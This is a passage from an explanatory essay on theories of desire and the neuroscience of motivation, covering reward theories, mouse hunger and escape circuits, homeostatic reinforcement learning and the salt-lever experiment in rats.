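4. The passer-by weighs it against other options and their likelihoods, and forms an intention.

According to Carruthers's book *Explaining our Actions* (2025), valence serves as a common currency for comparing options in the last step. Suppose the imagined roll produces 6 units of pleasure and catching the train produces 4. There is only an even chance that the bakery has any rolls left, but catching the train is certain. The roll is then worth 3 and the train 4, so the person walks on, though nobody does this sum consciously.

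On this view, pleasure represents adaptive value, which is roughly how much something helps or harms the organism. Greater pleasure represents greater value, as a taller column of mercury represents a higher temperature. This doesn't require words or concepts, so rats and infants can represent value this way too. The pleasure needn't be conscious either, and Carruthers gives the example of signals that the gut sends to the brain in response to sugar and fat.

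It follows that a desire can be correct or incorrect. If the roll would make the passer-by ill, the pleasure that is part of the thought of it misrepresents the roll's value, just as a thermometer can give a wrong reading. Most philosophers deny this because they think desires have a different direction of fit from perceptions: a desire is satisfied when the world changes to match it, while a perception is accurate when it matches the world. Carruthers thinks that only the intention that finally results has the direction of fit they attribute to desire.

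Carruthers also denies that desires are propositional attitudes. On the usual view, believing that you will eat a roll and desiring that you eat one are two attitudes towards the same proposition, where a proposition is something a sentence can express. But Carruthers thinks a desire is partly made up of an amount of pleasure, which isn't a proposition or part of one. A defender of the usual view might answer that eating the roll is the content of the desire and pleasure is the attitude. Carruthers can't accept this division, because on his account the pleasure is also a representation and adds to what the desire represents.

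Like every other affective state, a desire also includes an automatic motor urge, which turns into action unless the person inhibits it. *Explaining our Actions* discusses actions that such states cause directly, some of which only look goal-directed. The urge exists to change the world, so it has that direction of fit too. But it affects the weighing of options only indirectly. Holding back an urge can take effort, and the unpleasantness of that effort counts against holding back. A dieter at the bakery window therefore has to weigh both how good the roll seems and how tiresome it is to keep walking.

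Many philosophers instead explain pleasure in terms of desire, saying that a pleasure is an experience one wants to have or to continue. Carruthers objects that people enjoy finishing a tedious job but rarely want the finishing to go on, or to start another such job. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, also explains desire in terms of pleasure, but identifies desire with a disposition to feel pleasure in what one imagines. Because a disposition can persist during sleep, this version makes it easier to say that someone who is asleep still wants to learn French.

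Carruthers's account explains how something comes to look good more specifically than Stampe's or Oddie's, and it names parts that researchers could look for. But it mostly shifts the gap between perception and motivation to a later step. If pleasure represents how valuable an option is, it is one more piece of information, and we can still ask why information about value should move anyone. Some philosophers avoid this question by treating valence as a command, a view that Carruthers (2023) discusses as the main rival to his own. Carruthers answers that the decision process forms an intention to pursue the option with the highest expected value. That is plausible, but it means that the decision process motivates the agent, and pleasure only affects which option it selects.

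### Wanting without pleasure

Some addicts apparently want what they neither enjoy nor expect to enjoy, which should be impossible if every desire has pleasure built into it. Experiments also suggest that separate brain systems underlie "wanting" and "liking". Carruthers takes up this objection in *Liking versus Wanting*, a draft he abandoned after a reviewer pointed out its overlap with a paper by Holton and Berridge. The draft adds a milder example, in which a writer takes a break to play solitaire, decides that this will be the last game, loses, and starts another. By now the writer is bored, expects no pleasure from winning, and would be happy to get back to work.

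Habit doesn't explain the addict's case very well. Breaking a habit is rarely upsetting, but an addict who can't get the drug may be desperate, and one who can't inject it will snort it, even if that is unfamiliar. Emotions such as fear can also cause action without any prospect of good, as when a hiker runs from a black bear knowing that it would be better to stand and make a noise, but they don't easily explain why an addict may plan for days. The draft concludes that the craving is a goal, much like an intention, which the reward system has set up directly without first producing any pleasure. The distress comes later, when something blocks the goal.

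This is more than a change of label, because goals, unlike habits, predict flexible planning. But it is still a considerable concession by Carruthers. He can still hold that all *affective* desires contain pleasure, but only if he accepts a second route from perception to action that bypasses valuation. An explanation of what turns a percept into a motivational state must also cover that route.

### Desire as what drives learning

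In the version of Timothy Schroeder's reward theory that he developed with Nomy Arpaly, to desire something for its own sake is to constitute it as a reward, where a reward is whatever sets off a particular kind of learning. The theory does not appeal to pleasure or the appearance of good. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, explains that the brain's reward system takes in representations of what is going on and continuously calculates how much reward to expect and how much is arriving. The difference is the prediction error. If the system expected 3 units of reward and got 5, the error is +2, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat what it just did.

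Arpaly and Schroeder's example is Juan, an inexperienced dancer. His partner moves towards him, he steps back at the right moment, and the partner smiles. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, then the smile, or the approval behind it, is a reward for him. On their theory, desiring something consists in its being a reward in this sense. The desire is the lasting connection through which representing approval helps to produce the signal, so Juan has it even when he is asleep. The desire moves him to act because the reward system also sends signals to the brain areas that start movements. On this theory, Radioman has no desire for radios to be on, because a radio coming on is not a reward for him.

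Pober objects that reward arrives too late. People act to get something, but the system registers the reward only once they have it. Homer, for example, loved Milky Way bars as a child. He buys one, his mouth waters, and it turns out to be far too sweet. Since the bar didn't reward him, the theory implies that he hadn't wanted it. Arpaly and Schroeder could say that he wanted a certain taste and was wrong about which bar had it. Pober finds it more natural to say that he wanted the Milky Way, and identifies desire with the reward that the system *expects*. Arpaly and Schroeder had rejected this idea because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober replies that a desire can have the same sort of content as a prediction, and differs in what we should do when that content doesn't match the world. This brings the revised theory close to that of Carruthers, who also thinks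 that a desire can be mistaken.

Both versions tie desire to learning, which has odd consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on Schroeder's theory, a creature unable to move or feel could have desires if it could represent things and learn from reward in the right way. Conversely, an animal that hunted for food all day but could never learn from reward would desire nothing. Schroeder replies that desire is a natural kind, like water. People first identified water by its look and taste, chemists later discovered its composition, and a clear liquid with a different composition isn't water. Similarly, if one brain system produces the actions, pleasures and thoughts that we associate with desire, desire is whatever that system does.

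The defence works only if there is one such system and its job is learning. Carolyn Morillo concluded that activity in the same dopamine system was pleasure, and Pober acknowledges that researchers now dispute whether the circuits Schroeder picked out compute reward at all. The review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions an earlier step, Schroeder's reasoning that a reward is something one desires, so a theory of reward will reveal what desire is. In the everyday sense, "reward" involves deserving something or working for it, and the learning signal involves neither.

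Schroeder built on Fred Dretske's 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, which addresses the step from percept to movement more directly. Suppose a state in an animal's brain occurs when fruit is nearby and hardly ever otherwise. Dretske calls this state an indicator. At first it has no effect on what the animal does. One day the animal is hungry, happens to move towards the fruit while the indicator is active, and eats. The food reinforces the movement, and after enough repetitions the indicator comes to cause it. Learning has recruited the indicator *because* of what it indicates, since the movement would not have led to food if there had been no fruit. What the state means therefore helps to explain why the animal moves. Dretske counts the recruited indicator as a belief, and the state that made food reinforcing as the desire.

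Creatures that act without learning are a problem here too. Some moths dodge when they hear a bat, a response they inherited through natural selection. Dretske accepts that the moth's internal state indicates a bat and causes the dodge. But he denies that the state's meaning explains why this particular moth dodges, because nothing in the moth's own life connected the state to the dodge. So on his view the moth doesn't dodge for a reason. This position is consistent, but it leaves inborn behaviour needing a separate explanation. The learning he describes also can't begin until something is already rewarding. Before a hungry animal has learned anything about fruit, its first mouthful has to reinforce what it just did.

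## How do the senses and the body's needs produce an urge in the brain?

Dretske's hungry animal could learn about fruit only because eating was already rewarding to it. Mice have inborn circuits that make food and danger matter to them. Researchers can record from the cells in these circuits, switch them on or off, and see what the mouse does. This lets them study how a percept leads to a motivational state more directly than a thought experiment allows.

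### Hunger neurons go quiet when food appears

AgRP neurons are cells in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps regulate the body. If researchers activate these neurons in a mouse that has already eaten its fill, it eats voraciously. If they silence or destroy the neurons, a mouse stops eating. The neurons respond to hormones such as ghrelin, which signals hunger, and leptin, which reflects how much fat the body has stored. Researchers therefore used to think that the neurons' activity tracked the body's need for energy, rising gradually as a mouse used energy and falling gradually as it ate.

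In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) tested this view in awake mice. They gave the neurons a protein that glows more brightly when the cells are active, and measured the glow through an optical fibre. An injection of ghrelin raised the glow by 71 per cent within five minutes, as expected. In other mice, which had fasted overnight, activity fell by 37 per cent within five minutes after the researchers put a pellet of ordinary food in the cage. About 96 per cent of the drop came before the first bite, and most of it took only about 20 seconds.

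The size of the drop depended on the food and on how hungry the mouse was. A rubber stopper about as big as the pellet had little effect. Mice that had been eating freely showed no clear response to the pellet, but peanut butter lowered activity by 24 per cent in these mice and by 54 per cent in fasted ones.

Smell alone, the closest match to the bakery, reduced activity much less. When the researchers hid peanut butter in a covered container under the cage, activity fell by 12 per cent after a minute and returned to normal within eight minutes. When fasted mice could see and smell peanut butter but couldn't reach it, activity fell by 39 per cent after two minutes. Taking a pellet away before the mouse had eaten much brought activity back up, but this took minutes rather than seconds. The neurons seem to track whether the mouse is about to eat, and a smell is only weak evidence of that.

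The mice needed no training, but this doesn't prove that the response is inborn, because they already knew the pellets and had encountered peanut butter before. Chocolate is a better test because it was new to all of the mice. They responded to it the first time, although more slowly than they did by the fourth. They may have recognised it as food by instinct, or because it had something in common with peanut butter.

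Oddly, neurons that can make a mouse eat become less active just before it eats. Chen and colleagues suggest that these neurons mainly drive the search for food, which can stop once the mouse has found some. This doesn't explain why the mouse then eats. A small group of the neurons might become more active when food appears, which the population average would hide, but the size of the overall drop makes a large group unlikely. Another possibility is that hunger is unpleasant and the sight of food relieves it temporarily, but mice still eat because they have learned that the unpleasantness returns if they don't.

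Hunger can also outlast the neural activity that produced it. If researchers stimulate a mouse's hunger neurons, stop, and only then provide food, the mouse still eats a lot. But mice don't drink or take salt once the neurons for thirst or salt appetite have stopped firing.

Later work has separated the effect of seeing food from that of digesting it. *Nutritive, post-ingestive signals are the primary regulators of AgRP neuron activity* (2017) found that the sight and smell of food reduce AgRP neuron activity quickly but temporarily, whereas calories reduce it more slowly and for longer. Part of the rapid drop comes from inhibitory neurons elsewhere in the hypothalamus, according to *Dynamic GABAergic afferent modulation of AgRP neurons* (2016). *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance* describes a rapid increase in activity when researchers take a mouse's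 food away, and identifies a group of neurons that probably contributes to it. In *Cold-induced hyperphagia requires AgRP neuron activation in mice*, cooling the cage floor from 30°C to 14°C within a minute also raised activity. These findings fit Matthen's point that animals have to get hungry before their energy stores run low.

In the experiments, fasting changed how the hunger neurons responded to a pellet, which partly explains why the same pellet affects one mouse and not another. It doesn't explain why the mouse approaches the pellet, because a fall in activity could end a search but couldn't steer the mouse towards food on its left. More activity also doesn't always mean more eating. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* found that, in mice with constant access to food, cells that were probably hunger neurons fired more in the afternoon,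 when mice eat very little, than in the morning.

### From a looming shadow to flight

Danger can motivate an animal that has no unmet bodily need. Tiago Branco's laboratory at the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre in London studies this by letting a mouse explore an arena with a shelter, then showing it a dark spot that expands like an approaching predator. The mouse usually runs for the shelter when the spot has high contrast. When the spot is fainter, the mouse is less likely to run, and if it does, it starts later and runs more slowly.

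Two areas of the midbrain are essential to this response. The superior colliculus receives signals from the eyes and ears, and certain cells in its deeper layers become more active when the spot is more threatening. These cells excite the dorsal periaqueductal grey, or dPAG, where activity correlates with the decision to flee and the speed of the run. The dPAG cells stay quiet when a mouse runs equally fast while foraging. The connection between the two areas acts as a threshold because it is weak and unreliable, so a little activity in the colliculus usually has no effect on the dPAG. But the collicular cells also excite one another, which strengthens and prolongs their signal until it activates the dPAG.

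The laboratory tested this by interfering with each part in turn. Stimulating the relevant cells in either area with light made mice flee when there was no threat. When the researchers silenced the excitatory cells in the colliculus, mice fled from the spot in only 18 per cent of trials. Blocking only the connection between the two areas also stopped mice from fleeing, and stimulating the colliculus twice as hard did not reverse this. After a drug shut down the visual cortex or the amygdala, an area often associated with fear, mice still fled but ran less vigorously.

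When the drug shut down the dPAG, mice froze instead of fleeing, so the threat evidently still registered and affected their behavior. Activity in the colliculus can therefore contribute to a different response when running is not available, as well as begin a run.

*Primed to fire* (Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, 2026) explains how the dPAG responds so reliably to such a weak input. Yaara Lefler and colleagues recorded from inside single dPAG cells while mice escaped. The cells are silent during ordinary exploration but need only a tiny input to fire, thousands of times less than cells in some other parts of the brain. Some fired at a threat even when the mouse stayed where it was. The team then recorded hundreds of neurons at once and found that flight depended on how many cells fired, not on whether or how strongly any one cell did. The response was the same for threatening sounds and sights,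 so by this stage the brain has discarded information about what the threat was. The team had already found that inputs to the dPAG are more likely to trigger an escape when they arrive in rapid bursts (*It's not the wiring that matters. It's the rhythm*, Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, 2026).

Mice do not always flee when they see the same spot, so escape is not a simple reflex even though it has a threshold. *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior* reported that suppressing inhibitory neurons in a region that sends signals to the midbrain made mice more likely to flee from a faint spot, raising the chance from 37 to 82 per cent. Stempel, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape*, studied another source of inhibition, cells within the dPAG that fire constantly and inhibit its excitatory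 cells. Experience also affects escape. In *Prefrontal control of superior colliculus modulates innate escape behavior following adversity*, mice that had received an inescapable shock kept a longer safety distance from a threat long afterwards.

Evolution can also change the threshold. Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Decides to Flee or Freeze* describes Felix Baier's comparison of two related species of deer mice. The species that lives in open fields needed a stimulus roughly twice as strong to flee as its forest relative did. The threat activated the colliculus in both species, but stimulating the dPAG made only the forest mice speed up. Partly silencing the dPAG in forest mice made them flee as late as the field mice. The two species probably see the threat in much the same way but differ in how readily it makes them run.

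The body's needs could work in the same way. Lefler's team suspects that hunger might raise or lower the number of dPAG cells that must fire before a mouse runs, but they have not yet tested this. Food can affect whether a mouse runs. When a threat is weak, mice used to the situation are less likely to run if the food is more valuable. When the threat is strong, more valuable food makes them more likely to run, perhaps because it makes them more vigilant.

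Activity in the colliculus is plausibly a motivational state, because it makes flight more likely and more vigorous, and it starts before the movement does. In the study of shocked mice, 87 per cent of the collicular cells that responded to sudden acceleration began firing before the mouse sped up. But the same activity reflects how threatening the spot is, so it somewhat resembles Watzl's cake, whose attraction is part of how it appears. One could object that the colliculus only supplies information and the push comes from the dPAG. The mice that froze give this objection some support, because they show that a threat signal can lead to different actions depending on how the rest of the brain uses it. In either case, researchers can measure and change the state without waiting for the mouse to run, so describing it does more than relabel the behaviour.

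The escape circuit reveals less about how animals come to want new things. An expanding shadow is a very general sign of danger, so evolution could build in a response to it. Mice learn to avoid a place where they have seen several such shadows, and *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice* proposes that a history of harmless shadows makes the colliculus respond less. Both changes adjust an existing response to danger without adding a new thing to want.

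### Need as distance from a setpoint

Neither circuit explains how much a particular meal should matter to a particular animal. The psychologist Clark Hull proposed an answer in 1943. In his drive-reduction theory, a bodily need produces a drive, and whatever reduces the drive is rewarding. The theory dominated research on motivation for nearly two decades, but it lost ground because it could not explain several facts. Animals often eat before they are short of energy. Food delivered straight into a vein reduces an animal's need but does not reward it. People also work hard for money, which meets no bodily need until they spend it.

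Keramati and Gutkin (2014) revived the idea in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* by combining it with reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to act to get more reward. Models of reinforcement learning usually take the reward as given, but in homeostatic reinforcement learning it comes from the state of the body.

The theory starts with a list of bodily variables such as glucose, water and temperature. Each has a current level, *h*, and a setpoint, *h\**. Drive combines the distances between them:

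D = (Σ |h\* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Drive is calculated by raising the gap between each variable's level and its setpoint to the power *n*, adding up the results, and taking the *m*th root. The numbers *n* and *m* control how steeply drive grows as the gaps widen. The reward from an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

Suppose an animal has only one need, food, and let *n* be 4 and *m* be 2. Drive is then the square of the deficit. One unit of food has these effects:

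| Deficit before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| 1 unit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The same food is worth seven times as much to the hungriest animal as to the slightly hungry one, and it is mildly punishing to the full one because it pushes the body past its setpoint. This describes precisely how the two people outside the bakery can differ even if they smell the same thing.

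Thirst makes the food less rewarding. If the animal with a food deficit of 4 also has a water deficit of 4, its drive is the square root of 4⁴ + 4⁴, or about 22.6. One unit of food lowers it to about 18.4, so the food's reward is only 4.3. Keramati and Gutkin point to experiments in which one need suppressed interest in satisfying another, such as hunger inhibiting sexual behaviour.

The model also implies that the animal should avoid risk. Two units of food are worth 12 to the animal with a deficit of 4 and no thirst, while four units are worth 16. The animal should therefore prefer a certain two units to a coin toss between four units and nothing, which is worth 8 on average. These results require *n* to be larger than *m*, and *m* to be larger than 1. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), a review of the theory, prints the condition as *m*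 larger than *n*, but food would then become less rewarding as the animal got hungrier.

### Estimating what a meal will do

Digestion is too slow for an animal to wait and see how much its drive falls. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the animal estimates the effect from the food's sensory properties, such as taste, using learned or inherited associations. In their model, the reward is the estimated fall in drive. If drive is the square of the deficit, and a mouthful tastes like two units of food but contains only one, an animal with a deficit of 4 gets a reward of 12 (16 − 4), though its drive falls by only 7 (16 − 9).

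This explains why food infused into a vein isn't rewarding. The animal tastes nothing, so its estimate is zero. It also explains the appeal of saccharin, because the sweet taste raises the estimate even though saccharin has no calories.

A more detailed test used thirsty animals that had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and gave the animals a yellow one. For one group, the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and these animals soon switched to it, then pecked less as their thirst went away. For the other group, it sent the same amount of water directly to the stomach, and these animals never switched to it. In a related experiment, animals received some water by each route and stopped pecking once they had taken in a certain total, whatever the proportions. Tasting the water made pecking rewarding, while the total amount determined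 when the animals had had enough.

Cabanac's stomach-tube experiments show the second half of this pattern in people, because the glucose reduced the deficit without anyone tasting it.

Animals also learn from a drink's later effects on the body, though, and not only from its taste. Yoshida and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment that separated the effects of drinking from those of absorbing the fluid, and showed that mice can learn to prefer fluids that rehydrate them better. The theory can accommodate this if the late effects correct the estimate, so that a taste comes to predict what the fluid will actually do.

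Under the theory, the activity of hunger neurons can't be a direct measure of drive. Drive falls only when food has had its effect on the body, whereas the neurons respond as soon as the mouse notices the food. If their activity were drive, a starving mouse would get much of its reward from looking at a pellet and less from eating it. The rapid, temporary drop in activity looks more like the estimate, and the slow, lasting drop after calories arrive looks more like the real change in the body.

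The hypothalamus also has plausible connections to the system that learns from reward. Another group of its neurons, which release orexin, respond to hunger and excite dopamine neurons in the midbrain. These dopamine neurons seem to carry the prediction error. Some of them also respond directly to ghrelin, leptin and insulin. Hunger could therefore increase the learning signal that a mouthful of food produces, as the model requires.

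### Why chasing reward can keep a body stable

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that gets as much reward as possible, in their sense, also keeps its body as close as possible to its setpoints, provided that it discounts the future. The proof needs little more than rearranging a sum. Let γ be the fraction of its value that a reward keeps with each step of delay. For any course of action that ends at the setpoint:

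total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive along the way

The animal can't change its starting drive, so it gets the most reward by making the drive along the way as small as possible.

Suppose an animal has a deficit of 4, and each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth (γ = 0.9). If it eats four units immediately, its drive falls from 16 to 0 and it gets a reward of 16. If it instead starves itself until the deficit reaches 10 and then eats ten units, its drive first rises from 16 to 100, a reward of −84. Its drive then falls by 100, which is worth 90 after discounting, so the total is only 6. Without discounting, both plans would be worth 16, and the animal would have no reason to prefer eating immediately.

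Keramati and Gutkin see this as a reason why animals discount the future, but animals could have other reasons, such as the chance of dying before a delayed reward arrives. The proof also depends on accurate estimates. An animal that systematically overestimates the benefit of sweet food can get plenty of expected reward and still end up far from its setpoint.

The result follows from the way the theory defines reward, so it isn't evidence that brains calculate reward like this. It is still useful because the definition isn't circular. If reward were defined as whatever animals seek, saying that animals seek reward would tell us nothing. Here reward depends on temperature, glucose and other things that researchers can measure before the animal does anything. The proof also shows how a hungry dog could keep itself alive just by pursuing reward, without knowing what food does.

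Learning allows the theory to explain behaviour that Hull's could not. In one experiment, rats received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after a distinctive signal. Their temperature dropped by a large amount on the first day, but this drop gradually disappeared by the eighth. On the ninth day the rats got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Warming up initially moves the body away from its setpoint, so a simple drive-reduction theory predicts that rats should avoid it. But an agent that adds up drive over the following hours will accept the small early deviation because it prevents a larger one.

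An agent that learns from experience could die while finding out which bodily states are dangerous. In a simulation, Keramati and Gutkin started an agent 30 units from its setpoint with no knowledge of what its actions would do. Each action moved it one unit, and every step in the wrong direction made it less likely to repeat that step. In a million steps, it never got more than 40 units from the setpoint. It could stay within this range because it moved in small steps that it could easily undo. A real animal can die from one bite of a poisonous berry, so it needs inborn aversions or some other warning.

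### Appetites that don't follow the deficit

The theory has trouble even with food. A model with separate variables for sugar and protein could partly explain the banana experiment, but it couldn't easily explain why just smelling a food also makes it less appealing, because smelling adds no nutrients to the body. The animal's estimate of the food would have to fall, and the theory doesn't explain why it would.

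People and mice also eat rich food when they don't need it. Keramati and Gutkin account for this by adding a bonus to the reward from very tasty food, whatever the state of the body. In the worked example, a bonus of 3 would raise the value of a unit of food to a full animal from −1 to 2, so the animal would keep eating past its setpoint. The bonus reproduces overeating and fits the finding that peanut butter affects hunger neurons in mice that aren't hungry. However, because the bonus doesn't depend on need, the theory no longer explains all of food's appeal by drive reduction.

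Other wants don't seem to involve a bodily variable. Keramati and Gutkin restrict their theory to rewards with a corresponding regulatory system and describe social rewards and novelty as a key challenge. They also note that parents sometimes sacrifice themselves for their young, which is hard to describe as keeping the body stable.

The need for social contact is probably the easiest of these to bring into the theory. Yoshida and colleagues cite recent evidence that circuits in the hypothalamus track how much contact an animal has had and signal this to the dopamine system, much as they do with hunger. If a mouse seeks company more after isolation and less after plenty of contact, researchers have good reason to look for a setpoint. Bodily and social needs also interact, since hungry mice are less inclined to help others.

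Curiosity is harder to explain by drive reduction. Engineers often give artificial agents an extra reward for visiting unfamiliar situations or for making prediction errors, and Yoshida and colleagues suggest adding such a reward to the homeostatic one. This is sensible engineering, and it could help an animal find food before it needs any. But adding a separate reward for curiosity doesn't explain why finding things out is rewarding.

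Yoshida and colleagues mention a proposal that the financial goals people set themselves work as setpoints. Someone who aims to save £10,000 and has £6,000 would be £4,000 short, and each pound saved would reduce the drive. But this assumes the person already wants the £10,000. Researchers can find the bodily basis of a glucose setpoint without asking what the animal wants, whereas a savings goal only describes what the person is trying to get. If the proposal were right, going past the goal should also feel like overeating. But few people would be upset to find an extra £500 in their account, and people who want status rarely complain of having too much.

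## How does a neutral signal come to be wanted?

A coin or a bakery sign meets no bodily need, yet people can be strongly drawn to either because of what it leads to. A stimulus that has come to predict something good or bad is called a cue. Keramati and Gutkin's drive formula assigns reward to eating bread but not to seeing the bakery sign. The usual explanation, that the sign gains value through learning, explains a good deal, but an experiment with rats and salt suggests that a cue can go from repellent to attractive without any new learning about it.

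### Learning from errors

Temporal-difference learning is a method from computer science for estimating value from experience. Value, the reward to expect from now on, can be written as:

V = expected total of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ discounts later rewards, as in Keramati and Gutkin's proof. No animal can observe an endless series of rewards, but it doesn't have to. If its estimates are right, the value of this moment equals the reward now plus the discounted value of the next moment. Any mismatch is the prediction error:

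δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

A positive error means that things are going better than the estimate implied, so the animal raises V(now) by some fraction of δ.

Suppose a light comes on and food worth 1 follows one step later. The animal starts with no expectations, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and each error changes an estimate by half the error.

| Pairing | Value of the light afterwards | Error when the food arrives | Value of the food afterwards |
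|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| After many | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

In the first pairing, only the food gains value. In the second, the light leads to the food, already worth 0.5, so the error at the light is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the light gains half of that. Eventually the food arrives exactly as expected and causes no error. The light, which still comes on without warning, now produces a positive error.

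Midbrain neurons that release the chemical messenger dopamine behave much like this error. They respond to unexpected rewards and to cues that predict reward. They fire at their normal rate when an expected reward arrives and less when it doesn't. The match isn't perfect, since unexpected punishments excite some of these neurons.

After training with this method, the animal has only a number for the light. The number doesn't record whether the light predicts food, water or company, so researchers call the method model-free.

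### Is a cue's pull just its learned value?

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson used the term incentive salience for the pull that a cue or reward exerts on attention and approach. In *A computational substrate for incentive salience* (2003), McClure, Daw and Montague proposed that this pull is the expected future reward that temporal-difference learning estimates. On their account, dopamine both corrects the estimates and makes an animal more likely to take actions that lead to reward.

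They applied this to an experiment by Ikemoto and Panksepp, who trained rats to run along a one-armed maze to a bottle of sugar solution. The experimenters then injected drugs into the brains of some of the rats to reduce dopamine signalling. These rats ran much more slowly, but they drank as much as usual if the experimenters carried them to the bottle. Apparently they still liked the sugar but had lost the motivation to go and get it.

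In the model, a rat considers one step at a time and accepts it with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(δ − b)))

where δ is the prediction error that the step would bring, m sets how strongly errors affect choice, and b is the amount of dopamine signal that a drug blocks. If m is 2 and δ is 0.5, an undrugged rat accepts the step 73 per cent of the time. With b at 1, it accepts only 27 per cent of the time, so it takes much longer to reach the bottle.

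The model also explains why rats on a low dose of a dopamine-blocking drug ran normally at first, then slowed down over a later day of testing, much like rats that had stopped finding food at the end of the maze. In the model, a small b barely affects each choice, but it makes every reward register as slightly less than expected, so the learned values gradually fall. This is good evidence that dopamine affects learning as well as action. But the rats' bodily needs stayed much the same throughout, so it doesn't show that learned value alone determines how strongly a cue motivates an animal.

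### "Wanting" and "liking"

Berridge uses "wanting", in quotation marks, to mean incentive salience, and "liking" to mean the pleasure a reward gives when it arrives. Ordinary wanting, without the quotation marks, is a considered desire for something one expects to be good. Researchers measure "liking" in rats by filming their faces and paws. A sweet taste makes a rat stick out its tongue and lick its paws, while a disgusting one makes it gape.

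Dopamine seems to affect "wanting" much more than "liking". *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reports that raising a rat's dopamine makes it run more eagerly towards sweet food and work harder for it, but doesn't reliably change its facial reactions to sweetness. In another test, rats that had learned to press a lever for sugar pressed it in bursts whenever a sugar cue came on. The bursts got bigger after an injection of amphetamine, which boosts dopamine, into the nucleus accumbens, an area deep in the forebrain that receives much of the midbrain's dopamine. The drug didn't increase pressing between cues, so it probably hadn't made the rats value sugar more in general.

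When a lever appears shortly before food arrives in a dish, some rats go to the lever and nibble it, though this gains them nothing. Others go straight to the dish. Only the rats that approach the lever show a large rise in dopamine when it appears. Both groups have learned to expect food, so the difference is hard to explain if a cue's attraction depends only on its learned value.

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that "wanting" and "liking" are normally two aspects of one reward system. On this account, if an animal has an even chance of getting juice worth 1, its motivation beforehand is 0.5 and its pleasure on getting the juice is 1. The numbers differ only because the animal was uncertain beforehand. But the paper and Berridge, who treats wanting and liking as separate, are partly measuring different things. The paper defines liking by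 ratings of pleasantness and wanting by willingness to act for a reward, whereas Berridge relies on facial reactions and the pull of cues.

### The salt lever

Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether a cue's attractiveness can change without new learning. They fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid into the mouth. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a particular sound before the tube delivered a 9 per cent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, predicted a pleasant sugar solution, and another lever predicted nothing. The rats received the liquids whatever they did.

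The rats quickly learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats one night with two drugs that mimic a severe sodium shortage. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had never experienced this state. The next day, the rats saw the levers again, but no liquid followed.

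The salt lever attracted the animals the first time it appeared. Within a few seconds they were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it, and they pressed it over ten times as much as on any previous day. Until then, the salt solution had always tasted disgusting to them. According to temporal-difference learning, they should have kept avoiding the lever until they tasted the salt again and found it good.

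The rats' responses to the other levers help to rule out a general increase in excitement. The rats were no keener on the sugar lever than before, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing. Robinson and Berridge accept that experience with the sugar lever may have made the rats more likely to find a lever attractive, but this doesn't explain why only their response to the salt lever changed.

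Later that day the rats received the salt solution again. They showed about 40 times as many "liking" reactions as on any earlier day, and less than half as many disgust reactions. Tasting the solution didn't make the lever any more attractive, which suggests that the rats had nothing left to learn about its new value.

The researchers then gave the rats free access to salt for five days and tested them again without delivering any liquid. The lever became partly repulsive again. This is further evidence that the lever's value was not purely learned, because the rats' most recent experiences of the solution had been pleasant.

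To see which brain areas were involved, the researchers measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after being active, in 21 other rats. They compared rats in a normal state with rats that were short of sodium, some of which also saw the salt lever or tasted salt. Fos rose most in the rats that were short of sodium and saw the lever. It increased by about 1,700 per cent in one part of the nucleus accumbens, by more than 600 per cent in part of the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the accumbens, and by more than 450 per cent in the ventral tegmental area, which contains many dopamine neurons. Sodium shortage alone produced smaller increases in fewer areas.

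The groups were small, and the rise in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area often associated with value, was not statistically significant. Fos also can't show whether the activity made the rats approach the lever or resulted from gnawing it. An earlier experiment helps because its cue was a tone, which a rat can't approach or gnaw. Neurons in the ventral pallidum normally fired much more for a tone that predicted sugar than for one that predicted salt. Once the rats were short of sodium, the neurons fired at least as much for the salt tone as for the sugar tone, again before the rats had tasted any salt.

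The salt experiment is weaker evidence that "wanting" is separate from "liking", because both increased. More than 80 per cent of the rats showed "liking" reactions to the lever itself.

### Multiplying or adding

The idea that the body's state changes how strongly a cue attracts an animal is older than the experiment. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces it to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. Bindra proposed in the 1970s that a cue takes on some of the motivational features of the reward it predicts. Toates added in the 1980s that a cue's effect depends on the animal's current state, just as the pleasure of food depends on hunger.

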